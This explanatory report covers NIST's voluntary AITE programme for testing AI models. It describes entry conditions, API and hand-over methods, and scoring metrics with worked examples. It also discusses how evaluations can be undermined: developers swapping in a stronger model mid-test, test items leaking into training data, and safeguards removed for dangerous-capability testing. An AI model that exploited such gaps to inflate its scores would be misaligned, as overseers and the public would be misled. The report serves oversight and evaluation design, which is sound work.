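# Voluntary submission of AI models to government evaluators: entry conditions, common tests and comparable results

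## What does it mean to submit a model to a government evaluator?

Voluntary submission means that an AI model's developer lets a public body test the model, although no law requires it. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards, opened such a programme, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). A developer submits a model, NIST runs it on data the developer has never seen, and NIST publishes the score beside those of other models.

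NIST (2026) announced the programme on 27 July. Anyone with a model can have it tested if they accept the participation agreement and the rules. People who have an original dataset that outsiders cannot access can also submit it with a meaningful task, and will receive measurements of how leading models perform on it. The three opening tasks involve interpreting images from quantum devices, images from human genome data, and scenes that may show a public-safety emergency.

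The programme's road map (NIST, 2026) lists three purposes: to host such tests as a neutral third party, to use unreleased data, and to measure the state of the art across many tasks and fields. Using unreleased data keeps the test questions out of developers' training data and allows tests on data that its owners do not want to publish.

AITE opened with three tests and the results of a single model, which appears in NIST's *AITE Overview* as "Example Model 1", so the first developers to enter will have little to compare their results with. The long-term aim is a collection of hundreds of tests. NIST cautions in its *AITE FAQ* that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to new data, and that a published result is not an endorsement of a product.

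### The parts of a test

The developer is the organisation that builds a model and decides whether to submit it, as OpenAI does for its GPT models. NIST calls it the "model provider". A government evaluator is a public body that tests models it did not build, as NIST does in AITE.

The evaluator's software connects to the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for sending inputs and receiving outputs. In AITE's first tasks, the model receives text and an image and returns text. NIST used the same arrangement in ARIA, an earlier programme on the risks and impacts of AI. ARIA's rules, as quoted by the consultancy ML Strategies, required every application to implement NIST's API so that the agency could capture logs.

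Sequestered data, also known as blind data, are test data that the evaluator keeps from all developers. A laboratory's unpublished images would qualify if the laboratory gave them to NIST and to no developer. The secrecy is meant to prevent contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, which raises the model's score without raising its ability. For example, if a developer's training data include a public web page with a quiz and its answer key, the model may reproduce the key, and its score would then be a poor measure of how it handles new questions. The trade publication PYMNTS's article *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* contrasted AITE on this point with many public leaderboards, whose test data developers can access.

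The harness is the software around a model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory and limits on attempts. A model that gets a calculator and five tries at an arithmetic problem will usually outscore the same model with one try and no calculator. Any score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, even where the published table lists only the model.

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. A refusal hides what the model could have produced, so an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do may need a version without safeguards. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, only the developer can readily supply that version.

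The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. One example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. A government can test such a model without asking the developer. It cannot do this with a model that has not been released, so the developer's consent matters most before release.

### Developers, buyers and third parties

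Most testing of AI models happens inside the companies that build them. A developer tests its model throughout training and usually publishes some scores at release. It knows the model better than any outsider, and it chooses the tests, the harness and which results to publish.

A buyer tests more narrowly, to find out whether a product will do the buyer's own job. Governments are buyers too, and the US General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, has an agreement with CAISI, a federal centre that tests advanced AI models. NIST says the agreement is meant to support evaluation during procurement. A model can do well in such a test and still be a poor choice for a customer with different work.

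Third-party testing is testing by someone who is neither the developer nor the buyer of the model, and the tester need not be a government. Scale AI, a private company, tested roughly 30 advanced models on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it built in partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models were right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. The questions concern knowledge that could be used for good or harm, and models that recognised this in a question still answered it in most cases. The test therefore measured both chemical knowledge and how well safeguards worked.

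Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning that they improve more on the familiar questions than on the subject. Scale has an interest in this argument because it builds testing infrastructure for public and private customers. The argument is still sound, and NIST bases AITE on it. But a third party that is independent of the developer may still not be independent of others, such as its own clients and sponsors.

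### NIST, CAISI and AISI

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. The House Science Committee (2026) described it as a source of guidance and frameworks, including a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs AITE, the newest in a portfolio of evaluations managed by the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

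CAISI is also part of NIST, but it is separate from the AITE team. NIST names the Information Technology Laboratory and CAISI separately when it describes its work on AI. The AITE team measures how well models perform tasks that data providers bring to it. CAISI is the US government's main point of contact for AI companies. It evaluates abilities that could threaten national security, especially those related to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons, so a good AITE score on genome images is no evidence about what CAISI would find.

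The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. The centre's NIST web page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI remains the more useful name for most purposes, because the centre's main testing agreements and many of its assessments date from before the change.

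The US centre for AI safety is small. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, it receives $10 million a year and has no permanent director; the head of NIST fills the post for now. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the office could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection might bring the centre more prominence and money.

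The UK counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, and reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it in February 2025 and said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The minister responsible added that the institute's work would not change.

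### Open tests and negotiated access

AITE is open to anyone who can meet its conditions. The rules are public, and the results list the model and the organisation that submitted it. This follows the general practice of NIST, which describes its evaluations as widely accessible, with common tasks, data, metrics and measurement methods.

CAISI and AISI mostly work through negotiated pre-release access. A few developers make private agreements with a government, and its evaluators then examine a model before its public release. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

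Few of those results are public. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The first claim is somewhat overstated, since NIST still lists new publications from the centre, including one on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August. But GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, and an assessment of it doesn't show what CAISI found in the models that American companies submitted privately.

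The rules can be private as well. Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would disclose their models to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House finalised a framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key ones. By contrast, a developer considering AITE can read its test plans on NIST's website.

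Much of the difference comes from what the tests are for. An open test mainly measures performance, so a developer may want everyone to see a high score. Evaluators use negotiated access mainly to look for dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute's research questions include how much AI systems can assist with cyberattacks, and a high score on that is a warning. Publishing the details could also help an attacker choose a model. To test for dangerous abilities, CAISI often receives models with reduced or removed safeguards, which no developer would want to release publicly.

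Evaluators who look for danger also sometimes rank models in public. The AI Security Institute, for example, has published a comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, in which two recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. But these evaluators decide for themselves whether to publish, whereas AITE has a standing rule to do so.

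### Entry conditions, comparability and missing models

Entry conditions partly determine how much voluntary testing can contribute to the oversight of AI. AITE is open to any model that can work with its API and meet its evaluation criteria, but the developer must also sign an agreement, do the technical work and accept publication of a score that it cannot know in advance. These demands affect which developers enter, and so whose scores the public can read.

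Another is comparability, which means that a difference between two scores reflects a difference between the models and not between the testing conditions. PYMNTS wrote that AITE's participants would learn how they compare under "identical evaluation criteria". Common data and a common metric make scores from different companies easier to compare. Whether the scores are comparable enough depends on details such as the harness, which can favour one model over another even when all are tested with the same one.

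Under Britain's voluntary scheme, AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) covered reports that both companies might keep new models from the institute in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. It was the second such case for Anthropic within a month. Two months later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British regulation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). However carefully it tests, an evaluator without such powers can have nothing to report about the model that worries people most if its developer withholds it.

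## What must a developer do to have a model tested?

To enter AITE, a developer asks NIST for a place, signs a participation agreement, makes its model work with NIST's API and waits in a queue. It also accepts that NIST will publish the result under the model's name, whatever the score. NIST has published only an outline of these conditions, and AITE's public pages don't include the agreement or the API specification. The closest case with a full set of terms is ARIA 0.1, the 2024 pilot of NIST's earlier programme on AI risks.

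### AITE's conditions

A developer starts an application by emailing the AITE team. NIST's road map does not restrict applicants by size, country or sector.

The developer then signs the AITE Participation Agreement. It must also follow the AITE Evaluation Plan, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*.

Next, the model must work with the API and meet the evaluation criteria. All three opening tests require it to read images, and the public-safety test requires it to accept three images at once.

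NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so a university's small model goes ahead of a leading company's if it arrives first. With datasets that people offer, however, NIST will choose in the early phases based on how easily it can add each test and how much impact it expects the test to have.

NIST promises to treat submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits US agencies to protect, such as tax records and companies' confidential business information. Agencies must follow set rules when they store, mark and share it. The promise restricts what NIST may do with a developer's model, but it does not keep the model's score private.

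It is unclear whether AITE's security fully meets this standard yet. NIST's road map lists sufficient security for CUI datasets as an aim for the finished programme, but the FAQ says that anything submitted will receive CUI protection. These statements could both be true if NIST can already store a model safely but cannot yet run tests on other agencies' controlled data. A developer with a valuable model would still want to ask NIST which protections are already in place.

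Last, the developer must accept publication of its results under the names of the model and the organisation. The leaderboard will also give the dataset, task, metric, score and the score's uncertainty, and NIST plans to update its summary reports at least once a year. NIST's public rules include no option for developers to see a score before deciding whether to publish it.

### Four phases of growth

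NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases. The programme opened in Phase 1, during which NIST will accept "a very limited number" of additional models and tests, mainly to practise working with outsiders. It will accept a small number in Phase 2, when it also wants a wider variety of tasks, and a large number in Phase 3. Phase 4 is meant to be permanent, with a large and growing number of models and tests.

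NIST has given no figures or dates for these phases, and says the timing will depend on its capacity and on how many people take part. The schedule had testing begin in August 2026. In the middle of that month, NIST's public *AITE Test Results* still listed only Example Model 1, with a submission date of 1 May, and contained no sign of an outside developer.

With so few places, the order of submission matters more than it would in a large programme. If NIST admits five models in Phase 1, they will be the first five submitted with complete paperwork, which may not be the five the public most wants to compare.

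### What an applicant cannot know in advance

NIST says that each AITE task will have its own submission protocol. But the public conditions leave a developer without answers to several practical questions:

- Does the model stay on the developer's computers, or must NIST receive a copy?
- How many requests must the model handle, and how quickly?
- May the developer keep a record of the test questions?
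- Can it withdraw after testing has begun?
- How long will NIST keep whatever the developer hands over?
- May a company submit a model that someone else built?

NIST may answer all of these when a developer applies. Until then, a company's lawyers and engineers cannot work out what entry would cost.

NIST's terms for other tests suggest what a developer would probably have to accept. For example, NIST's *Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation Participation Agreement* (2024) covers a test of software that recognises people by their voices. A developer can withdraw without being mentioned in the final report only until NIST receives its software. After that, NIST may publish all the results with the developer's name. In return, NIST agrees to protect the software as proprietary business information, use it only for the agreed test, and not pass it to third parties without written permission.

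NIST appears to have adapted that agreement from an older one, since the signature page still refers to the "Face Recognition Vendor Test". NIST may well have reused parts of it for AITE too.

NIST also runs the GenAI challenges, a series of tests of generative AI. It provides the full agreement only during registration, but its public rules require participants to own the algorithm they submit or have the owner's permission. Participants must make at least one valid submission and send a representative to a workshop afterwards. They may publish their own results, but they may not use NIST's name or their ranking in advertising. If AITE has a similar rule, a company could not advertise a high ranking, although journalists and customers could still read it on NIST's website.

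### ARIA 0.1, a documented case

NIST posted the agreement, evaluation plan and interface code for ARIA on its public page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, so a developer could read the terms before applying.

The pilot tested chatbots built on large language models in three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to suggest food that suited a person's diet, and in Pathfinder it had to give travel information without confidently stating falsehoods. NIST planned to test every chatbot with scripted prompts, attempts by people to make it break its rules, and ordinary use by volunteers.

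Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, set out the technical requirements:

- The application had to hold a dialogue in text and accept prompts of at least 512 characters.
- It could adapt to the user within a session, but NIST had to be able to reset it to the same starting state throughout the testing period.
- It could not carry information about users or their conversations from one session to another.
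- It had to take the details of the task from the conversation, such as which series the user did not want spoiled.
- Software had to generate every reply, with no human help from the developer's side.
- The application had to implement ARIA's API.

Developers also had to plan for up to 2,000 exchanges in each scenario. They could use any combination of automated technologies to produce the replies.

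Some of these requirements keep the test results valid. If an application stored one tester's tricks in memory, the next tester would face a different application, and the order of the testers would affect the result. If an employee could step in to correct a reply, NIST would be measuring the employee as well. Schwartz and colleagues, however, call the 512-character minimum arbitrary and say they chose it to focus on regular use.

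#### Paperwork and the data transfer agreement

The application process had seven steps. The developer read the data transfer agreement and requested a place through an online form. NIST accepted the request and sent further instructions, and the two sides completed the agreement. NIST then sent a submission form and a secure upload link. The developer adapted NIST's interface code to its own application, returned the form with a description of its system, and uploaded the login details NIST needed.

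Developers could find the system description harder to provide than the programming. Schwartz and colleagues asked them to describe fully the system's components, including the underlying language model and any safeguards, and the data used to build the submission. Developers also had to describe their own testing and their computing infrastructure. A university group might readily provide all this, but a company that regards its training data as a trade secret might not, even if it had no objection to the test itself.

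Under NIST's *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*, the application stayed on the developer's servers. NIST received connecting software and login details, but no right to administer or change the developer's system. It had to delete what it received within 60 days of the project's end, except one secure copy it could keep as a record of compliance.

The terms gave the application's replies much less protection. NIST classed them as non-proprietary and could publish them, along with the testers' prompts and the assessors' judgements, after anonymising them. It could also share them with other developers in the project. Either side could end the ARIA agreement with 30 days' notice, but NIST could keep using any replies it had already collected.

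The agreement also described ARIA as exploratory research and ruled out its use for oversight or certification. A developer that signed was helping NIST learn how to test.

#### How the terms changed, and who took part

NIST changed its terms on naming participants during 2024. In May, NIST (2024) told prospective participants that they could choose to be anonymous. In June, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that NIST would identify all participants by name. The plan's API section was still marked as forthcoming. When NIST (2025) reported on the pilot, it labelled its example applications A, B and C. AITE's published outline could also change, so the signed agreement matters more than the FAQ.

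*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the ARIA pilot. The burden of entry may have kept others away, but the pilot was also small by design, and the plan allowed only about two weeks for registration, from 15 to 30 August 2024. ARIA's turnout shows that a NIST programme open to all can begin with very few entrants, but it is a poor basis for predicting turnout at AITE, which has no closing date and asks for models rather than purpose-built chatbots.

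### What API compliance fixes and what it leaves open

An API lets the evaluator use one program to test many models. In ARIA, each developer wrote a small connector between NIST's software and its own application. The connector had to perform five operations: open a connection, close it, report a version, start a new session, and send text and return the reply.

To comply with the API, a developer had to accept a string of text from NIST's software and return a string, even if its own system delivered replies word by word. The command to start a session had to clear the previous conversation, and each reply had to include a true-or-false value that recorded whether the model had produced a result.

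Session state also matters in AITE, even though its tasks consist of separate questions. The public-safety test has 3,000 questions, and a model that remembered earlier image sets could compare each new set with those instead of judging it alone.

Developers who comply with ARIA's API can still decide almost everything behind the connector. For example, one could pass each question to a single model, while another could run ten copies and return the most common answer. The version report does little to show which setup a developer used, because Schwartz and colleagues let each team decide what to write in it.

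Even the treatment of errors is only partly settled. NIST can see from the true-or-false value that a request failed, but the scoring rules still have to specify how long to wait for a reply, whether to try again and what score to give a missing answer.

### An illustration: one request and a malformed reply

In AITE's public-safety test, a simple case, the model receives a fixed prompt and three images from a video, and answers "yes" or "no" (NIST, 2026). The test specification does not include the prompt, so the wording and numbers below are invented.

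For example, the evaluator's software might send a request with trial number 0417, three images in chronological order, and this prompt: "Do these images show evidence of a public safety event? Answer yes or no." A valid reply contains the trial number, a value confirming that the model produced a result, and the word "yes". The software compares that word with the correct answer and records the model's answer as right or wrong.

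Suppose the model replies, "There may be smoke in the second image, but I cannot be certain." The connection worked and the model produced text, so an error signal like ARIA's would indicate success. But the reply is neither "yes" nor "no", so the evaluator needs a rule for handling it.

Imagine a model that faces 100 trials with an event and 100 without. On the trials with an event, it answers "yes" 80 times and "no" 10 times, and gives 10 malformed replies. On the others, it answers "no" 85 times and "yes" 5 times, again with 10 malformed replies. Its error rates depend on the rule:

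| Treatment of a malformed reply | Events missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as wrong | 20% | 15% |
| Count it as "no" | 20% | 5% |
| Count it as "yes" | 10% | 15% |
| Leave the trial out | 11% | 6% |

The evaluator could also ask again, which gives the model an extra attempt, or have a person or another model interpret the reply, which adds a second judgement that may be wrong. Leaving out the trial favours a model that avoids difficult questions, because its score then comes only from the questions it did answer.

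Every rule in the table is defensible, but developers need to know which one applies. A company that knows malformed replies count as wrong can make its model answer in one word in an afternoon. In NIST's metric for this test, a false alarm counts 20 times as much as a miss, so the choice between a 5% and a 15% false-alarm rate could affect the score more than a real difference in ability.

None of the three test specifications covers how NIST would handle an invalid answer. For the public-safety test, NIST gets the output, compares it with the correct answer and computes the error rates. In the quantum test, NIST (2026) asks for three probabilities, and a model might reply with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. These are in the right format but add up to 1.3, so they cannot be the probabilities of three mutually exclusive states. NIST could rescale them, score them as they are or reject them.

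In ActEV, a series of tests for software that detects activities in video, NIST (2019) warned that it would reject malformed output. It also gave participants software that checked the format, so they could find formatting errors before submitting.

### Three ways to hand over a model

A developer can give an evaluator access to a model through a remote endpoint, an internet address that accepts requests while the model runs on the developer's own computers. It can instead supply packaged software, which is a complete program that the evaluator runs, or the weights, which are the model's parameters. An evaluator who receives only the weights supplies the rest of the software.

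A remote endpoint keeps the developer's model secret but exposes the evaluator's test items. The other two methods do the reverse.

| | Remote endpoint | Packaged software | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the test items? | Evaluator and developer | Evaluator only, if the software cannot send data out | Evaluator only |
| Can the model change unnoticed? | Yes | No, if the evaluator keeps the same file | No, if the evaluator keeps the same file |
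| Main cost to the developer | Writing a connector and running the model during the test | Making the software run on the evaluator's machines | Little for an open-weight model; risk of theft for a closed one |
| Developers it tends to exclude | Those who cannot host a model | Those who build on another company's model, or whose model is too large for the evaluator | Those who keep their weights secret |

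NIST has not said publicly which method AITE uses. Example Model 1 is open source, so NIST could have run it on its own machines, but that would not show how NIST will test a closed commercial model.

#### Remote endpoints and the leak of test items

ARIA used remote endpoints. This suited companies with closed models, because the weights never left their servers. It also suited small firms that had built an application on another company's model, since they had no weights to hand over.

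The drawback is that the evaluator must send every test item to computers that the developer controls. Under ARIA's agreement, the developer could record the dialogues on its side but could not publish the testers' part of them. This did limited harm to ARIA because testers could write new prompts as they went along.

It would matter more in AITE, which relies on secret, fixed datasets. A full run of the genome test would send 10,000 images and prompts to the developer's servers. The correct answers would stay with NIST, but the developer could work out many of them. In the public-safety test, one person spending ten seconds on each set of images could label all 3,000 sets in a little over eight hours. The developer could then train its next model on the labelled images. This could also happen unintentionally, since a routine system for storing user requests might save the images and another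 team might later add them to the training data.

Developers that return with new models would gain the most because, unlike newcomers, they would have had a chance to study the test. With remote endpoints, AITE's protection against contamination would depend on the developer's conduct. The promise of CUI protection would help only if the agreement also bound the developer.

An evaluator can reduce the risk by banning developers from storing the test items or by replacing the items after each round. It is hard to check from outside whether developers follow a ban. Replacing the items is safer but expensive, especially when experts must label the data, and it makes scores from different rounds harder to compare.

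A remote model can also change during the test. The developer might install a routine update halfway through, or send the evaluator's requests to a stronger version than customers receive. NIST could repeat some questions and look for differences, but many models give varying answers to the same question anyway. NIST therefore largely had to trust developers to follow ARIA's rule that the starting state must not change.

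#### Packaged software in ActEV

In ActEV, NIST ran two kinds of test side by side. In one, developers downloaded the videos, ran their software on their own hardware and sent NIST the output. They promised not to examine the test videos by eye, but NIST could not easily check this. In the other, they submitted software that NIST could operate through a standard set of typed commands. NIST ran it on its own hardware, using videos it had withheld from developers, and posted the results on a public leaderboard.

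When NIST runs the software, the developer does not need to receive the test videos. NIST must also prevent the program from sending them out, for example by disconnecting the machine from the internet. The developer cannot change the software unnoticed, because NIST holds the file and can run it again if someone questions the result. Developers also hand over their software for NIST's face recognition tests.

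The developer's main burden is making the program work on unfamiliar machines. If the program fails on a particular video, the developer cannot look at that video to find out why. In the speaker recognition test, developers must also encrypt and digitally sign each submission, which protects it on the way to NIST and confirms who sent it.

This method worked for specialised video software. It is harder to use for the largest language models, because a developer would have to trust NIST with the model's weights, its most valuable asset, and NIST would need many expensive chips to run the model. Firms that rent access to someone else's model could not take part, because their software could not reach that model from a disconnected machine.

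#### Weights

Handing over the model's weights gives the evaluator the most control. The evaluator can choose the prompts and settings, run the model as often as it likes, and keep an exact copy for later comparison. The test items stay on its own machines. But the evaluator must also set the model up correctly, and a mistake in the setup could lower the score.

Handing over the weights adds almost no risk for the developer of an open-weight model, since anyone can already download them. For the developer of a closed model, a leak from the evaluator would be irreversible. CUI rules would limit who at NIST could handle the weights, but they could not remove that risk. Companies with closed models may share them with governments under separately negotiated terms, as some do before release, but an open programme that required weights would probably deter most of them.

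## How does a common test turn answers into comparable scores?

NIST gives every model the same questions, which it calls trials, and compares each answer with the correct one. It then uses a published formula to turn the results into a single number. To interpret that number, a reader needs to know what a model would score by guessing and how much the score could vary by chance.

NIST dates Example Model 1 to autumn 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but they show how the scoring works. Lower is better on all three tests:

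| Test | Trials | Metric | Example Model 1 (95% interval) | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.222 or less |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) | 0.5 |
| Public-safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) | 1 if normalised, 0.01 if not |

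NIST's results do not include the last column, but anyone can calculate it from the formulas. Example Model 1 did worse than guessing on two of the tests. On the public-safety test, it did either very well or very badly, depending on which version of the cost NIST published.

### Quantum dots

A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that can trap individual electrons. To tune one, a researcher changes the voltages on its electrodes and records the electrical response in an image called a charge stability diagram. NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) gives the model a small patch of such a diagram and a fixed prompt. The model must reply with three probabilities, one each for the patch showing no dot, a single dot and a double dot.

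The correct answers are probabilities too. An algorithm converts each diagram into a wireframe and uses established physics to work out how likely each state is. Four experts then independently checked the labelled diagrams. NIST's results page describes the answers as "expert-labeled", which slightly overstates the experts' role.

For each patch, NIST takes the difference between the model's probability and the correct one for each state, squares the three differences and averages them. The score is the mean over all 641 patches. For example, suppose the correct probabilities are (0, 1, 0), meaning the patch certainly shows a single dot. A model that answers (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) has an error of (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 3, or about 0.047. A model that answers (0, 0, 1) puts all its probability on a wrong state and gets the worst possible error, about 0.667.

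A program that ignored the image and always answered (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) would have an error of at most 2/9, or 0.222, on any patch. If the correct probabilities are a, b and c, its squared differences add up to a² + b² + c² − 1/3. The squares of three probabilities that sum to 1 total at most 1, so the error is at most (1 − 1/3) / 3 = 2/9. Example Model 1 scored 0.27, and even the lowest value in its interval, 0.24, is worse than 0.222.

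The model may still have learned something from the images. Consider a model that picks the right state for 60% of patches but always assigns its choice a probability of 1. If the correct answers are themselves certain, its error is 0 on those patches and 0.667 on the rest, which gives a score of 0.27. If it instead gave its first choice a probability of 0.6 and its second choice 0.4, and one of the two were always right, its score would improve to 0.16 with the same first choices.

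The metric therefore reflects both how well a model tells the states apart and how well it judges the reliability of its answers. A developer whose model scores 0.27 might improve that score a good deal just by making the model less confident.

### Genome variants

A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome, and software "calls" a variant when it reports one. In each of the 10,000 trials in NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026), the model sees an image of sequencing data from a small region of the genome and a prompt listing the variants called in that region. The model must decide whether all the calls are correct. NIST based the correct answers on a highly accurate assembly from several sequencing technologies, and experts confirmed them.

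A miss occurs when the model accepts a list that contains a mistake, and a false alarm when it rejects a list that is entirely correct. The score is the average of the two error rates:

score = (P(miss) + P(false alarm)) / 2

Unlike the percentage of wrong answers, NIST's score does not depend on the mix of correct and incorrect lists. If 9,000 of the 10,000 lists were correct, a program that accepted every list would be wrong only 10% of the time, but NIST's formula would give it 0.5 because it would miss every mistake and raise no false alarms. A coin toss would also score 0.5 on average.

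Example Model 1 scored 0.5606, and its whole interval lies above 0.5, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If every reply was valid, the answers contained some information about the images, because reversing them all would have given a better-than-chance score of 0.4394. But invalid replies could also explain the result. A model that guessed at random on 88% of trials and gave invalid replies on the rest would score 0.56 if NIST counted invalid replies as wrong. NIST has not published the separate error rates or the number of invalid replies.

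The score also applies only to hard cases. Most of the genome contains no variants, so NIST selected difficult regions. A model that scored 0.05 on these regions would not necessarily get 5% of its decisions wrong across a whole genome.

### Public-safety events

Each yes-or-no question in NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) uses three frames from a scripted video, mostly filmed from a distance. Human annotators determined the correct answers by watching the videos.

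NIST weights the two kinds of error according to how they would affect a dispatcher. A missed event has a cost of 1 and a false alarm a cost of 20. NIST also assumes that an event is taking place 1% of the time in practice, whatever the share in the test data. This gives a raw cost of:

raw cost = 1 × 0.01 × P(miss) + 20 × 0.99 × P(false alarm)
= 0.01 × P(miss) + 19.8 × P(false alarm)

To make the result easier to interpret, NIST divides it by the lowest cost that a program could achieve without looking at the images. Always answering "yes" costs 19.8, and always answering "no" costs 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 gives:

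normalised cost = P(miss) + 1980 × P(false alarm)

A program that always answers "no" therefore has a normalised cost of 1, and a useful model should score below that.

The formula comes from NIST's tests of speaker recognition, and the AITE document still contains some of the wording about matching a "target individual". NIST's *2016 Speaker Recognition Evaluation Plan* treated both errors as equally serious and assumed that the target speaker was present in 1% or 0.5% of cases. These assumptions gave false alarms weights of 99 and 199, compared with 1,980 in AITE.

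With a weight that large, a single false alarm can dominate the score. If none of the 3,000 trials contained an event, one false alarm would be a rate of 1 in 3,000 and would add 0.66 to the score. Some trials do contain events, so the actual increase is larger. Two false alarms would add at least 1.32, so even a model that caught every event would score worse than a program that always answers "no".

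#### Two readings of 0.0688

If the published 0.0688 is a normalised cost, Example Model 1 raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of events, which would be an excellent result. If it is a raw cost, the model had a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.3% and did almost seven times worse than a program that always answers "no".

NIST's results page describes the metric as a weighted combination of the two error rates, which could mean either the raw or the normalised cost. The normalised cost is the more natural reading, because the specification makes it the final metric. The width of the interval does little to distinguish the two. It would fit a normalised cost with no false alarms if about 180 trials contained an event and the model missed 12 or 13 of them, but a raw cost with nine or ten false alarms would give an interval of similar width. NIST could show which cost it reported by publishing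 the two error rates.

#### What happens if the costs are swapped

It is surprising that NIST treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed emergency, since the same document warns that a slow response can cost lives. With the costs swapped, the weight on false alarms would be (1/20) × (0.99/0.01), or 4.95. The change could reverse a ranking, as these two invented models show:

| Model | Events missed | False alarms | Cost with weight 1980 | Cost with weight 4.95 |
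|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 40% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Alert | 5% | 1% | 19.85 | 0.10 |
| Always "no" | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each weight can make sense in practice. A city that checked 1,000 cameras once a minute would get roughly 14,000 false alarms a day from the alert model, and its dispatchers might soon ignore them. A small control room that guards a few dangerous sites might accept a 1% false-alarm rate to miss fewer emergencies. A leaderboard with one cost function can serve only one of these buyers well. If NIST also published the two error rates, each buyer could apply its own weights.

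### How certain are the scores?

NIST calculates a 95% interval for each score by bootstrapping. For the public-safety test, this means drawing 3,000 trials at random from the original 3,000 and putting each one back before the next draw, so some trials appear several times in the new set and others not at all. The software calculates the score for that set and repeats the process, usually thousands of times. In the simplest version, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these scores. NIST does not state which version it used.

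More trials usually give a narrower interval. The genome interval extends about 0.011 either side of the score, while the quantum interval, which is based on far fewer trials, extends 0.03.

Bootstrapping has a serious weakness when the model makes no errors of one kind. If the original data contain no false alarms, no resampled set can contain any. The interval then includes no uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, although the model might well raise a false alarm on the next trial.

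Drug researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a particular side effect. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. This limit is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of 3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical writers were discussing the rule by 1975.

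Even if Example Model 1 raised no false alarms, the test had at most 3,000 trials without an event, so the model's true false-alarm rate could still be about 3/3000, or 0.1%. Multiplied by 1980, that rate adds 1.98 to the cost. The published interval ends at 0.104, but the data cannot rule out a cost of around 2, twice the cost of always answering "no". To bring the possible contribution of false alarms below 1, NIST would need about 5,940 trials without an event and without a false alarm.

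A stricter rule from speaker recognition would require many more trials. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a guide to software for analysing speaker recognition tests, recommends at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms for a sound estimate of both error rates. If a model raised one false alarm in every 1,980 trials without an event, the rate at which false alarms alone bring its cost to 1, it would need about 59,400 such trials to produce 30 false alarms.

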